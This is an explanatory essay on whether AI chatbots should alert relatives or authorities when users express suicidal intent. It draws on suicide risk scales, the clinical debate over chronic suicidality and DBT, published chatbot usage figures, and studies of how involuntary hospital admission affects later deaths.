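# Should AI assistants raise an alarm whenever a user expresses suicidal intent?

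## What counts as suicidal intent, and what an assistant could do about it

An AI assistant is a general-purpose or companion chatbot built on a large language model. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the most widely used. Some users tell assistants that they want to die, and the assistants nearly always reply by suggesting a crisis line or some other source of help. People still disagree about whether the company that runs the assistant should also tell someone else, and if so, whom and on what evidence.

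Some bereaved families, litigants and lawmakers want a relative or the authorities to be alerted automatically when a user says they want to die. People may confide only in a chatbot, as one mother recounts in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), and her family found the conversations only after the death. Clinicians have a duty to breach confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and on this view a company with the same knowledge has much the same duty.

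The objection is that a statement of suicidal intent is a poor guide to how much danger someone is in. Many people who make one are not about to act, and an alarm can itself do harm by bringing police to their door or putting them in hospital against their will. People who expect this may stop telling anyone how they feel. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, report that many already keep quiet for this reason.

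### From a wish to an attempt

Clinicians commonly grade suicidal thoughts with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview by the psychologist Kelly Posner and colleagues. The systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk* reports that the scale has 18 items in four sections and has been adapted for more than 100 languages. The first section sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels.

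| Level | What the person reports | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Passive ideation |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself, with no method, plan or intention to act | Active ideation |
| 3 | Such thoughts, and at least one method considered, but no specific plan and no intention to act | Active ideation |
| 4 | Such thoughts and some intention to act on them, without a specific plan | Active ideation with suicidal intent |
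| 5 | Some intention to act, and a plan worked out in part or in full | Active ideation with suicidal intent |

Suicidal intent therefore begins at level 4, and a person can have it without being certain they will act. Someone who has suicidal thoughts but is sure they will never act on them is at level 3 or below.

On the full interview form, the *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, the interviewer asks everybody the first two questions and asks the other three only if the person has had thoughts of killing themselves. The interviewer then asks about the person's worst thoughts, including how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can stop them, what has held the person back and what the reasons were. Of two people at the same level, one might have a thought that passes in seconds, less than once a week, while the other has it for most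 of every day and cannot stop it.

*Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, a clinical guide from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, ranks four kinds of suicidal behaviour in a separate section. Preparatory acts, such as writing a note or giving possessions away, go beyond words or thoughts. In an aborted attempt, the person begins and then stops themselves. In an interrupted attempt, someone or something else stops them. An actual attempt is a potentially injurious act done with at least some wish to die, whether or not it causes injury.

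Non-suicidal self-injury falls outside this ranking. It means deliberately damaging one's own body without suicidal intent, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz list past self-injury, along with past attempts, among the most reliable indicators of later risk. But a user who reports self-injury has not said that they want to die, and an alarm that doesn't distinguish self-injury from suicidal intent will misinform whoever receives it.

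Taken literally, "I want to die" belongs at level 1. For a test of chatbots in September 2026, reported in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote opening messages to match the scale. They used "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up" for level 1, "I have thought about killing myself" for level 2, and a message announcing an end "today" for levels 4 and 5. Real users' messages do not match the levels so neatly. Someone with a complete plan may type only that they want to die, and an interviewer would find out about the plan by asking the next question. An assistant that reacts to the sentence alone has the answer to only one of the five questions, so it is reacting to passive ideation unless something else in the conversation shows more.

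Nor do people stay put. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that a person can move toward crisis and back again, sometimes within a single conversation.

### The same sentence from three people

Judging severity also requires considering how long the suicidal thoughts have lasted. Chronic suicidality means suicidal thoughts, and sometimes attempts, that persist or recur over months or years. *Chronic Suicidality vs. Acute Crisis*, a page from CAMS-care, a company that trains therapists in one treatment for suicidal patients, describes clients for whom such thoughts have become a "new normal" alongside a job and a family. The immediate danger may be lower most of the time but high during some episodes.

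Acute suicidality is a marked rise in danger over hours or days. An event such as bad news may trigger it, and CAMS-care describes narrowed "tunnel vision" thinking, bodily alarm and a peak that can arrive within minutes. Clinicians call such a rise in someone with long-standing suicidality acute-on-chronic risk.

In *Therapeutic risk management of the suicidal patient*, Wortzel, Homaifar and colleagues proposed that clinicians rate every patient's acute and chronic risk separately. In schemes of this kind, a patient can be at high chronic risk and low acute risk at the same time. High acute risk means that the person intends to die and cannot stay safe without outside help. Low acute risk means that the person has no current intent, no specific plan and has made no preparations.

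Three invented cases show the difference.

In a chronic case, a 41-year-old woman has typed "I want to die" to an assistant on most Sunday nights for six years. She has no plan and no intention of acting. Her therapist knows about this, and she goes to work on Mondays.

In an acute case, a 23-year-old man who has never had suicidal thoughts before loses his job and his partner in one week. He has not slept for two nights. At three in the morning he types "I want to die" to an assistant, and he intends to kill himself before dawn.

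A year later, the same woman is an *acute-on-chronic* case. Her therapist has moved away, she has stopped going to work, and on Saturday she gave her cat to a neighbour. On Sunday night she types "I want to die".

A rule that triggered on the sentence alone would have sent about 300 alerts about the woman before the one that mattered, and her sister, or whoever received them, might well have stopped reading them. If the rule had been adjusted to discount her statements, it would have missed the one on that last Sunday. That Sunday differed from the earlier occasions because she had changed from her own baseline, which an assistant can notice only if it keeps some record from one conversation to the next. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was researching how to make its safeguards hold across several conversations. Psychiatrists do have such a record, but they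 still disagree about how to treat people in the woman's position.

### What an assistant could do

The possible responses run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

1. *Keep talking.* The assistant listens and replies. Nobody else learns anything.
2. *Ask about safety.* The assistant asks whether the user is thinking of acting, has a plan, or is safe at this moment. These are close to the Columbia questions.
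3. *Refer.* The assistant tells the user about a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. Making contact is up to the user.
4. *Hand over to a live human.* The assistant connects the user directly to a counsellor. Clinicians call the equivalent a "warm handoff", and Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which it worked better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety.
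5. *Notify a chosen contact.* The company tells an adult whom the user named in advance.
6. *Notify a parent.* The company tells a parent or guardian, whom a teenager may not have chosen.
7. *Request emergency dispatch.* The company asks for police, an ambulance or a crisis team to go to the person, with or without consent.

Escalation covers the last four, because each brings another human into the matter. Referral does not.

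The first three are distinct acts, though one reply can include them all. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In their first replies, the chatbots gave a referral 99.7% of the time but asked about the user's safety 72.6% of the time, so in more than a quarter of first replies they recommended help without finding out how urgent the need was. Some specialists think even a referral is too little. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone with intent to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing the risk.

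The ranking is rough. A teenager who is afraid of a parent may find a call to that parent worse than a visit from a crisis team. One step can also lead to another, since a counsellor who takes over a conversation may judge the danger imminent and call the police, as some crisis lines do. Consent can change the order too. An adult who signs up for alerts to a friend might bitterly resent the same alert if it came unannounced.

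ChatGPT now has versions of the alerts to chosen contacts and to parents. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to live human support. However, OpenAI had said in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it would contact the authorities about a user under 18 if harm was imminent and it could not reach the parents.

Professionals can disagree even about the milder steps. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

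### Two ways to be wrong

Any escalation rule will sometimes fail to trigger when a person is about to attempt suicide. The user suffers the consequences, possibly death, and their family suffers afterwards.

The opposite error is raising an alarm about someone who was in no immediate danger. Here too the user is harmed first, by a frightened family, a visit from the police, or perhaps an involuntary stay in hospital. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a forced rescue is more dangerous for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. A false alarm also burdens relatives and emergency crews, and it harms other users if they conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

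A missed emergency is easier to notice than a needless alarm, because it can leave a transcript, a grieving family and a lawsuit. The only effect of a needless alarm may be that the person confides less the next time, and it is unclear who would count such cases.

A company can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed cases, or the reverse, but it can hardly eliminate both. OpenAI describes the problem in terms of precision (how many of the flagged conversations really are unsafe) and recall (how many of the unsafe conversations get flagged), and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test for such a disease catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are not, so about one flag in a hundred would be right. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer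 healthy people but miss more of the sick. OpenAI has reported errors of that kind too, acknowledging that its classifier, the program that flags dangerous content, sometimes underestimates severity.

Precision in OpenAI's sense is also easier to achieve, because a reviewer can read a conversation and decide whether it contains suicidal intent. Predicting whether the person will go on to attempt suicide is harder, and the share of alarms followed by an attempt, the positive predictive value, may be far lower. Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice*, conclude that studies in high-income countries have repeatedly shown the traditional measures for predicting risk to be ineffective, and those measures are for clinicians with a patient in front of them. Human review can filter out jokes and misread sentences, but it cannot determine who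 will attempt suicide. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that a reviewed notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

### How many users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The number of people this represents depends on how many use ChatGPT each week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave 1.2 million, which corresponds to 800 million weekly users. NPR gave more than 1.35 million, based on 900 million. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of that would be 1.8 million.

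The last figure needs the most caution because it depends on the share not having changed since 2025, and OpenAI warned at the time that its estimates might change materially. The total is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that the company's published method counts logins and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts can be counted twice. An estimate of between one and two million a week is about as precise as the evidence allows.

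The 0.15% figure measures what people type, as OpenAI's systems classify it. OpenAI's wording points to the upper end of the Columbia scale, so the figure should exclude users who only wish to be dead. An alarm triggered by "I want to die" would therefore go off for more people than the figure suggests. OpenAI's second figure, 0.05% of messages, also includes implicit signs and ideation without intent. It is smaller only because it is a share of messages, and most messages, even from people in distress, are about something else.

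Neither number counts attempts or deaths. OpenAI gave no precision or recall for the detection behind them, and did not separate chronic from acute cases. That separation matters because the same weekly figure could come from very different groups of people. If the same 1.2 million people came back every week, the year's total would be 1.2 million, most of them presumably in the position of the woman on her ordinary Sundays. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The actual total is somewhere between the two, and can't be worked out from the published figures.

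The weekly count matters most for automatic alerts. One alert per flagged user would mean about 170,000 alerts a day at the lower headcount and 257,000 at the higher. OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts cover only adults who have signed up, and what the company calls "a small team of specially trained people" aims to review each case in under an hour.

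## Outpatient care for people who are suicidal for years

The psychiatric debate over chronic suicidality developed around one diagnosis, borderline personality disorder. In its 2024 guideline, the American Psychiatric Association describes the disorder as a long-term pattern of unstable relationships, an unstable self-image, impulsive acts and quickly shifting moods. Between 1.4% and 2.7% of Americans have it at some point in their lives. The association estimates that more than 90% of people with the disorder injure themselves and about three quarters attempt suicide. Most get better, and in clinical samples about 85% no longer meet the diagnostic criteria within ten years.

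People without the disorder can also remain at risk for years. Tyrer, Tyrer and Yang (2022), in *The influence of personality disorder in predicting suicidal behaviour*, followed 210 patients with anxiety and depression for 30 years. At the five-year assessment, 51.6% of those with a personality disorder had attempted suicide, as had 29.3% of those without one. At 12 years the figures were 25.7% and 11.9%. Attempts only roughly indicate how long suicidal thoughts lasted, but these figures suggest that chronic suicidality is not limited to one diagnosis. *A Southeast Asian expert consensus on the management of major depressive disorder* advises clinicians to consider separating acute from chronic risk in depressed patients too.

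Still, nearly everyone in this debate is writing about patients with borderline personality disorder who have a therapist. Someone who expresses suicidal intent to an AI assistant may have neither the diagnosis nor a therapist.

### The argument against treating each statement as an emergency

Fine and Sansone (1990), in *Dilemmas in the management of suicidal behavior*, urged clinicians who treat borderline patients to distinguish acute suicidal states from chronic ones. They accepted the usual emergency measures for acute states but argued that the same measures may set back treatment in chronic ones. They also complained that the law and professional ethics had developed with acute cases in mind and made no allowance for chronic ones. Sansone (2004), in *Chronic suicidality and borderline personality*, compared what the two kinds of suicidal thinking mean to the patient and discussed the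 risks of sending a chronically suicidal person to an acute ward.

Joel Paris, a psychiatrist at McGill University, set out the reasoning in a literature review, *Chronic Suicidality Among Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder* (2002), and in *Managing Suicidality in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder* (Psychiatric Times, 2006). He starts with the purposes suicidal thoughts serve for the patient. Someone who feels unable to control her life can still decide whether to continue it. Knowing there is a way out can make a bad night bearable. A patient who does not expect people to listen may talk of suicide to show them how much she is suffering. On this account, the woman who types "I want to die" on most Sunday nights may do so partly to get through the night.

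On prediction, Paris cites a study in which borderline patients had made an average of three attempts each. If between 4% and 10% of such patients eventually die by suicide, as he reports, there are roughly 30 to 75 attempts for every death, and presumably many more statements than attempts. Threats and attempts peak when patients are in their twenties, but the average age at death was 30 in one follow-up study and 37 in another. Paris concludes that patients don't usually die in the years when they most alarm their therapists. That is a reason for calm early on, but it also means that the deaths tend to come after everybody has had years to get used to the threats.

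Paris, drawing on the psychologist Marsha Linehan, argues that active attempts to prevent suicide tend to reinforce the behaviour they are supposed to treat. This is the most disputed step in the argument. If a therapist offers extra sessions, late calls or a hospital bed whenever a patient talks of suicide, and less when she talks about her job, suicidal talk brings her more care than anything else she can say. Reinforcement means that she is then likely to talk of suicide more, without any deceit or even awareness.

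The idea now appears in routine paperwork. Sung and Focht (2023), in *Suicide Risk Assessment and Documentation*, give clinicians at the University of Washington a form that lists reasons for not choosing more intensive care. One is that the threat of suicide is best seen as "operant behavior", meaning behaviour maintained by its consequences, so a stronger response would probably increase the risk. Another is that more intensive care might damage the relationship with the therapist without a compensating benefit.

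Rescuing patients from each crisis also takes time away from therapy. Fowler (2012) describes therapists who react to their own fear by managing one crisis after another, until they and their patients lose sight of what they had agreed to work on. Paris thinks the lost time matters because patients with borderline personality disorder stop being suicidal when they find meaningful work and a network of relationships, and repeated admissions interrupt both.

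Therapists may know all this and still admit the patient because they fear a lawsuit if she dies. Paris argued in his 2002 review that this fear should not be the basis for admission. The same fear could lead a company that runs an AI assistant to send needless alerts.

Those who accept the argument disagree about what to do in practice. By Paris's account, Linehan would tolerate an overnight hospital stay at most, while Otto Kernberg, a psychoanalyst, advised therapists to tell patients and families openly that they could not ultimately prevent a suicide. John Gunderson, one of the best-known psychiatrists in the field, was more accommodating. In *Borderline Personality Disorder*, Gunderson and Ridolfi recommend that therapists take little initiative to rescue patients but readily comply when a patient asks for protection, a principle they call "false submission". The therapist tells the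 patient that hospital probably won't help, agrees to it if she still wants it, and then talks with her about why she asked. Under Gunderson's approach, a patient can have an alarm raised if she wants one, but nobody raises it without her agreement.

### The argument for acting

The main reason to act is that many of these patients die by suicide. In *Borderline Personality Disorder and Suicidality*, Oldham (2006) put the suicide rate among borderline patients in treatment at 8% to 10%, and most of the older follow-up studies found rates near 10%. Two later prospective studies, published in 2003 and 2005, found rates closer to 4%, though Paris warned that they may have mainly tracked patients who stayed in treatment. Temes and colleagues reported in 2019 that 5.9% of 290 borderline patients had died by suicide over 24 years. The American Psychiatric Association now gives a range of 3% to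 10%. The lower figures weaken the claim that one in ten will die by suicide, but even 4% is a very high rate for people who are mostly young when they enter treatment.

Critics also dispute the reinforcement argument's description of patients. Clinicians who see self-injury as a way of getting a response can come to think that the patient does it on purpose and could stop. Oldham calls that a mistake. Motives vary between patients and over time in the same patient, and researchers only partly understand them. He also cites an estimate that self-injury doubles a borderline patient's risk of suicide, so a therapist who has learned to stay calm about it may underreact to a warning sign.

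A case in Psychiatric Times' *Assessing Suicide Risk in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder* shows how hard the theory can be to apply. "Anita", 24, came to a crisis service two days after discharging herself from hospital. She had been attempting suicide about once a month. She was drinking heavily, had recently been raped, expected to lose her job, and thought her family doctor was fed up with her. The team judged her chronic risk to be moderate to high, but also saw a clear rise above that level and admitted her for a few days.

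The team noticed that this was one of the only times Anita had come for help without first injuring herself badly. A strict reader of Linehan might object that the team had just rewarded a crisis, but if the admission reinforced anything, it may have been coming for help before a serious injury. Clinicians can't use the theory of reinforcement to predict which behaviour a response will strengthen, because that depends on what the patient thinks the response is for.

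The crisis team worked from a model that the psychiatrist Paul Links and colleagues published in 2003. In this model, patients with a history of repeated attempts have a raised baseline risk of suicide, and clinicians look for signs that the risk has gone above that baseline. A short admission does little to lower a baseline that has been high for years, but it may bring the risk back down to it. A study by Yen and colleagues, also from 2003, supports looking for such changes. It found that patients' depression or substance use had worsened in the month before a suicide attempt, compared with the usual fluctuations in other months.

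Nobody in this debate has good evidence on whether hospital admission reduces deaths. Paris is right that no study had shown that it does, and the outcome research covered in the next section has its own problems. But the Psychiatric Times case report points out that suicide is so rare that such a benefit is hard to prove in any group of patients, so the missing evidence doesn't show that admission fails. Recommendations for hospital care rest on expert opinion, as Oldham concedes, and recommendations against it largely do too.

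The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Fine and Sansone accepted emergency measures in acute states, and Links's model leaves chronic risk to outpatient care. Paris had criticised the American Psychiatric Association's 2001 guideline for allowing admission whenever the danger was serious. The association now advises that therapy can usually deal with chronic risk when there is no acute risk on top of it, and that significant acute risk may require hospital admission. *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry*, a review from June 2026, takes the same position and adds that confusing the two kinds of risk leads to too much treatment for some patients and too little for others.

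Whether clinicians can see the rise in time is still disputed, and the American Psychiatric Association is not confident that they can. Patients who always have suicidal thoughts and frequently injure themselves look much the same on a dangerous day as on an ordinary one, and some attempts are impulsive and come without warning. If clinicians often miss the rise, the case for tolerating suicidal statements is weaker, even if it is sound for patients at their baseline.

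### How dialectical behaviour therapy handles a suicidal call

Linehan built dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) around these ideas. It combines weekly individual sessions with a class in skills such as tolerating distress and managing emotions. Patients can telephone the therapist between sessions. Oldham notes that DBT therapists expect patients to call freely, and above all before acting on an impulse to harm themselves.

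Suppose the woman with the Sunday messages were in DBT and rang her therapist at ten at night. In a short call, the therapist would check how much danger she was in, ask what had happened that evening, and coach her in using one of her skills to get through the next few hours. At the next session, they would go back over the evening step by step, find the problem that had led to the suicidal thoughts, and work on other ways to solve it.

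A patient gets more contact with her therapist if she calls before harming herself than if she calls afterwards. Under Linehan's rule, the therapist takes no extra calls for 24 hours after an act of self-harm, except to make sure that the patient's life isn't in danger. The scheduled session still goes ahead, so the rule is narrower than the temporary loss of sessions that Paris describes. One drawback is that a patient who wants to talk that night has a reason to hide an injury.

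Some therapies don't encourage patients to call their therapist between sessions. In transference-focused psychotherapy, which comes from Kernberg's work, patients usually name in advance an emergency room they will go to or a number they will call. The therapist protects the regular sessions and leaves emergencies between them to emergency services.

Linehan and colleagues published the first randomised trial of dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) in 1991, in women with borderline personality disorder who repeatedly harmed themselves. Over a year, the women in DBT harmed themselves less often and spent fewer days in psychiatric hospital than those who received the usual care in the community, but they did not report less suicidal thinking. An alarm triggered by suicidal statements might therefore have gone off equally often in both groups, even though the DBT group harmed themselves less.

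The usual care in that trial may have been poor, so in a second trial, published in 2006, Linehan and colleagues compared DBT with treatment by therapists whom local mental health leaders had nominated as experts. They assigned 101 women to one or the other for a year and followed them for another year. Women in DBT were about half as likely to attempt suicide and were admitted to hospital less often for suicidal thoughts. This result fits Paris's view better than it fits the case for frequent admission.

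In a larger trial, McMain and colleagues (2009) assigned 180 patients to a year of either DBT or "general psychiatric management", a well-organised treatment that combined psychodynamic therapy with medication. Suicidal behaviour and self-injury fell substantially in both groups, with no significant difference between them. DBT's rules about telephone calls may therefore matter less than steady, competent treatment from someone who knows the disorder. None of these trials was large enough to show an effect on deaths.

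More recent work is compatible with that reading. *Suicide Risk in Personality Disorders*, a systematic review from 2023, found some evidence that psychosocial treatment protects borderline patients against suicide attempts, and that the effect may depend on the treatment's length and intensity. *The Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality compared to enhanced treatment*, published the same year, reports a trial of a different therapy for suicidal inpatients. The researchers recommended that therapy for people in a first crisis, but thought DBT was probably better for the chronically suicidal.

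### Rating acute and chronic risk separately

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has turned the distinction into a procedure that uses the separate ratings Wortzel and colleagues proposed. Sung and Focht reproduce the table that links each rating to an action.

| Rating | What the clinician finds | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| High acute | Suicidal thoughts with intention to die, and inability to stay safe without outside help | Hospital, with observation until the person is on a secure ward if needed |
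| Intermediate acute | Suicidal thoughts, often without intention, and ability to stay safe alone | Consider hospital; otherwise frequent contact, repeated reassessment and a safety plan |
| Low acute | No current intention, specific plan or preparation, and shared confidence that the person can stay safe | Primary care, sometimes with outpatient therapy |
| High chronic | Long-standing suicidal thoughts, often with past attempts, lasting illness and few coping skills | Regular mental health care, a safety plan, routine screening and training in coping skills |
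| Intermediate chronic | A similar history, but with coping skills, reasons for living and a fairly stable life | Regular mental health care and a safety plan |
| Low chronic | Little mental illness, or illness with strong support, and no history of suicidal thoughts under stress | Care as needed |

The two ratings give nine combinations. The clinician uses the acute rating to decide what to do now and the chronic rating to decide what care the patient needs over the following months. Even a high chronic rating is not by itself a reason to send someone to hospital. The 23-year-old who lost his job and his partner in a week, whose acute risk is high and chronic risk is low, would probably go to hospital and might need little care a year later. A patient with low acute and high chronic risk would stay at home with a therapist, a safety plan and regular appointments, possibly for years.

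The woman who types on Sunday nights falls in different parts of the table at different times. On an ordinary Sunday she has no suicidal intent or plan and has made no preparations, and she and her therapist are both confident that she will be safe, so her acute risk is low. She has had suicidal thoughts for six years, but she also has a job, a therapist and some ability to cope, so her chronic risk is intermediate. She already has the regular care and safety plan that the table prescribes, so nobody needs to do anything that night.

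A year later her therapist has moved away, she has stopped going to work and she has given away her cat. Her chronic risk is now high, because most of what had kept it lower is gone. Her acute risk can't be rated low, because that rating requires that the person has made no preparations. Sung and Focht count giving away possessions as a behavioural sign of intent, so a clinician need not wait for her to state it. The clinician would ask whether she intends to kill herself and whether she can stay safe until morning without help. If she can, and she gave the cat away for a reason unrelated to suicide, an appointment within a day or two and frequent contact might be enough. If she can't, the table suggests admitting her to hospital.

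Clinicians can apply the table consistently enough, but it is much less certain that their ratings identify who will die. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) examined 269,374 evaluations of 153,736 patients. After 144 of these evaluations, the patient died by suicide within 30 days. The clinician had rated acute risk as low in 73 of those 144, just over half.

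The ratings did have some predictive value. Within 30 days, a suicide followed about one in 800 evaluations with a high acute rating, compared with one in 2,600 with a low one. But the chronic rating predicted suicide about as well over the same period, with one in 850 for high and one in 3,250 for low. *Dialectical behavior therapy for justice-involved veterans*, a 2026 trial protocol, defines chronic risk as a "propensity toward increases in immediate risk", which fits this result better than a definition based on the coming months. Someone with high chronic risk may be safe today but more likely than most people to become acutely suicidal next week.

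After Saulnier and colleagues adjusted for everything else in the evaluation, neither rating predicted suicide within 30 days. Treatment may explain part of this, because patients with high ratings were probably more likely to get hospital or closer care, which may have kept some of them alive. Patients' reports of suicidal thoughts did predict suicide, with a rate about three times as high after adjustment. Yet only about one in 1,400 evaluations that recorded such thoughts preceded a suicide within the month, even among patients whom the health service already had reason to worry about.

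### What the therapist has and the assistant usually lacks

A therapist who decides not to raise an alarm relies on knowing what is normal for the patient. She has heard the patient say "I want to die" many times and has seen what happened afterward. She may also know details of the patient's life, such as a pet cat. An assistant has only what the user chose to type, even if it keeps a record of earlier conversations.

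A better record might not be enough. Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk*, gave three chatbots the Veterans Affairs table and full descriptions of four fictional veterans, ten times each. ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for all four every time, which is partly understandable because human clinicians had rated three of them at high acute risk. Across all three chatbots, however, recommendations followed the chatbots' own ratings of chronic risk and had no clear relation to their ratings of acute risk. The chatbots were more inclined to recommend hospital for "Lupe", whom the clinicians had rated at intermediate acute and high chronic risk, than for "Linda", whom they had rated at high acute and low chronic risk. This is close to the error Fine and Sansone had warned about in 1990. The researchers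 asked about chronic risk immediately before asking for a recommendation, which may have tilted the answers. They ran the test in July 2024, and newer models might do better.

Patients in therapy have also usually agreed in advance on what will happen in a crisis. A DBT patient knows that she can call and what response she will get. A patient in transference-focused therapy knows which emergency room to go to. Most users of AI assistants have made no such agreement, so an alert can come as a complete surprise. Adults who have named a trusted contact are an exception, but they have only agreed on who will hear about a crisis. They still have no plan for what they and the assistant will do during one.

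Outpatient therapists also have a continuing relationship with their patients. *A Date With Death*, a paper on patients who say they will kill themselves at some future time or if some event occurs, recommends that therapists treat the statement as a communication to explore, which they can do because they have weeks to explore it. The relationship also gives patients a reason to be candid, since people disclose suicidal thoughts more readily when they feel understood, as the 2026 emergency review notes. Assistants may have some of this advantage, because people confide in them. But an assistant will talk for as long as the user likes, at any hour, after every suicidal statement. If Linehan is right about reinforcement, that much attention could encourage the crises she was trying to reduce, even if the assistant never raises an alarm.

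Paris's case for tolerating suicidal talk therefore only partly supports an assistant staying quiet. He wanted therapists to stop chasing crises so that they could treat the problems behind them, but an assistant doesn't treat anyone by declining to raise an alarm. That may not matter much for someone who already has a therapist, like the woman on her ordinary Sundays. But someone who has told only the assistant may have no treatment for an alarm to disrupt. A therapist who decides not to call anyone on Sunday night expects to see her patient on Thursday, and if the patient doesn't come, she can ring to ask why.

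## What hospital admission does to suicidal patients

When relatives or the police act on an alarm, they often bring the suicidal person to an emergency department, where a physician decides whether to keep them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a worried relative can call a public hotline. An official approves 84% of such calls, and the police take the person to hospital. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) report in *A Danger to Self and Others* that physicians there committed 78% of the people they evaluated for the first time. If both percentages apply to the same callers, about two in three calls lead to an involuntary stay, usually of five days or less. An AI company that alerts a relative may start this process.

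The complaint that admission interrupts therapy would matter little if admission reliably saved lives. But that is hard to establish, and the most frequently cited statistic is also the easiest to misread.

### Deaths after discharge

Suicide rates are very high among people who have just left a psychiatric hospital. Chung and colleagues (2017) pooled 100 studies from five continents, with almost 18,000 suicides after discharge. According to the research digest NEJM Journal Watch, the overall rate was 484 suicides per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), more than 40 times the global rate. In studies with figures for the first three months after discharge, the rate was 1,132, or about one patient in 350 who would die by suicide in that time. In studies that followed patients for more than ten years, the rate was still 277.

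Suicide risk is highest in the first days after discharge. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate of 3,000 suicides per 100,000 person-years for the first week, or about one for every 1,700 discharges. *Early Post-Discharge Suicide in Mental Health Patients* covers 26,426 suicides over 20 years by people who had recently used British mental health services. Only 826 of these, about 3%, happened within a week of discharge, roughly half of them in the first three days.

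This evidence doesn't show that hospitals make people suicidal. Physicians admit the patients they think are in most danger, and these patients would have a high death rate afterwards even if every admission had helped.

Suicidal people who never enter a psychiatric ward also die by suicide at high rates. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings* (Wang, Swaraj and colleagues) pooled 115 studies of people who had gone home from emergency departments or general wards after suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their suicide rate was 483 per 100,000 person-years, almost exactly the rate for discharged psychiatric patients. The match is partly a coincidence, because many of the psychiatric patients were not suicidal on admission. For those who were, the rate was more than four times higher, according to UNSW, the Australian university behind the psychiatric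 meta-analysis. This could be because psychiatric wards admit people at higher risk, or because admission itself does harm.

Researchers can try to correct for selection by matching patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with similar patients who were not. *Suicide and all-cause mortality following routine hospital management of self-harm* reports on 31,725 people who came to hospital after harming themselves. Of the 1,800 who were admitted to a psychiatric ward, 28 died by suicide within a year, about two and a half times the rate among the others. After matching, the difference disappeared. But patients whom clinicians had referred to outpatient care still had 1.86 times the suicide risk after matching. The clinicians had probably noticed signs of danger that were missing from the records, since an outpatient appointment is unlikely to nearly double anyone's risk. If so, matching may not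 have fully corrected the figure for admission either. With only 28 deaths among admitted patients, the researchers could not have ruled out a modest benefit or harm from admission.

A large randomised trial would settle how admission affects suicidal patients, but few physicians would agree to decide at random whether to release someone who might die. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* mentions two small experiments, neither of which detected an average effect of admission on later suicidal behaviour.

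### When physicians disagree

Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 first evaluations in Allegheny County's emergency departments from 2014 to 2023. The next free physician there takes the most urgent patient on the list, so chance largely determines who evaluates whom. Physicians varied widely in how often they committed patients, from 64% near the bottom of the range to 93% near the top. The researchers compared people who had come to the same hospital at similar times but had seen different physicians. If chance determined who saw which physician, these people were equally ill on arrival, and later differences between them come from the physicians' decisions.

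Emanuel and colleagues' estimates imply that if 10,000 patients saw physicians whose tendency to commit patients was ten percentage points higher, there would be about 830 more hospital stays and, within three months, about eight more deaths by suicide or drug overdose, or roughly one extra death for every hundred extra stays. They put the risk of such a death without a hospital stay at 1.1%, so a stay nearly doubled it. A stay also raised the risk of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

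These estimates apply only to "judgement-call" patients, whom some physicians would commit and others would release. The method compares outcomes between strict and lenient physicians, so it cannot show how hospital affects people whom all physicians would commit or all would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43% of the people evaluated were judgement calls, although they cannot tell which ones.

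The 23-year-old who intends to kill himself before dawn is probably not a judgement call, because almost any physician would keep him in the emergency department if he told the truth there. The finding gives no reason to think that hospital would harm him, and releasing him because of it would be a serious mistake. The woman who gave away her cat could well be a judgement call, especially if she was vague about her intentions.

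The result for deaths is also less certain than "nearly doubles" suggests. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 extra deaths per hundred stays. Emanuel and colleagues also made the comparison in two other standard ways and got 0.5 and 0.6 extra deaths per hundred stays, neither of which was statistically significant. Most of their other checks gave estimates close to the original or higher, and the estimate after a year was 2.4.

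The deaths include accidental overdoses as well as suicides. Only about half of the evaluations followed a reported suicide attempt, and many of the rest concerned danger to other people or an inability to look after oneself. The researchers used only each person's first evaluation, so they cannot say how a later commitment affects someone who has been suicidal for years.

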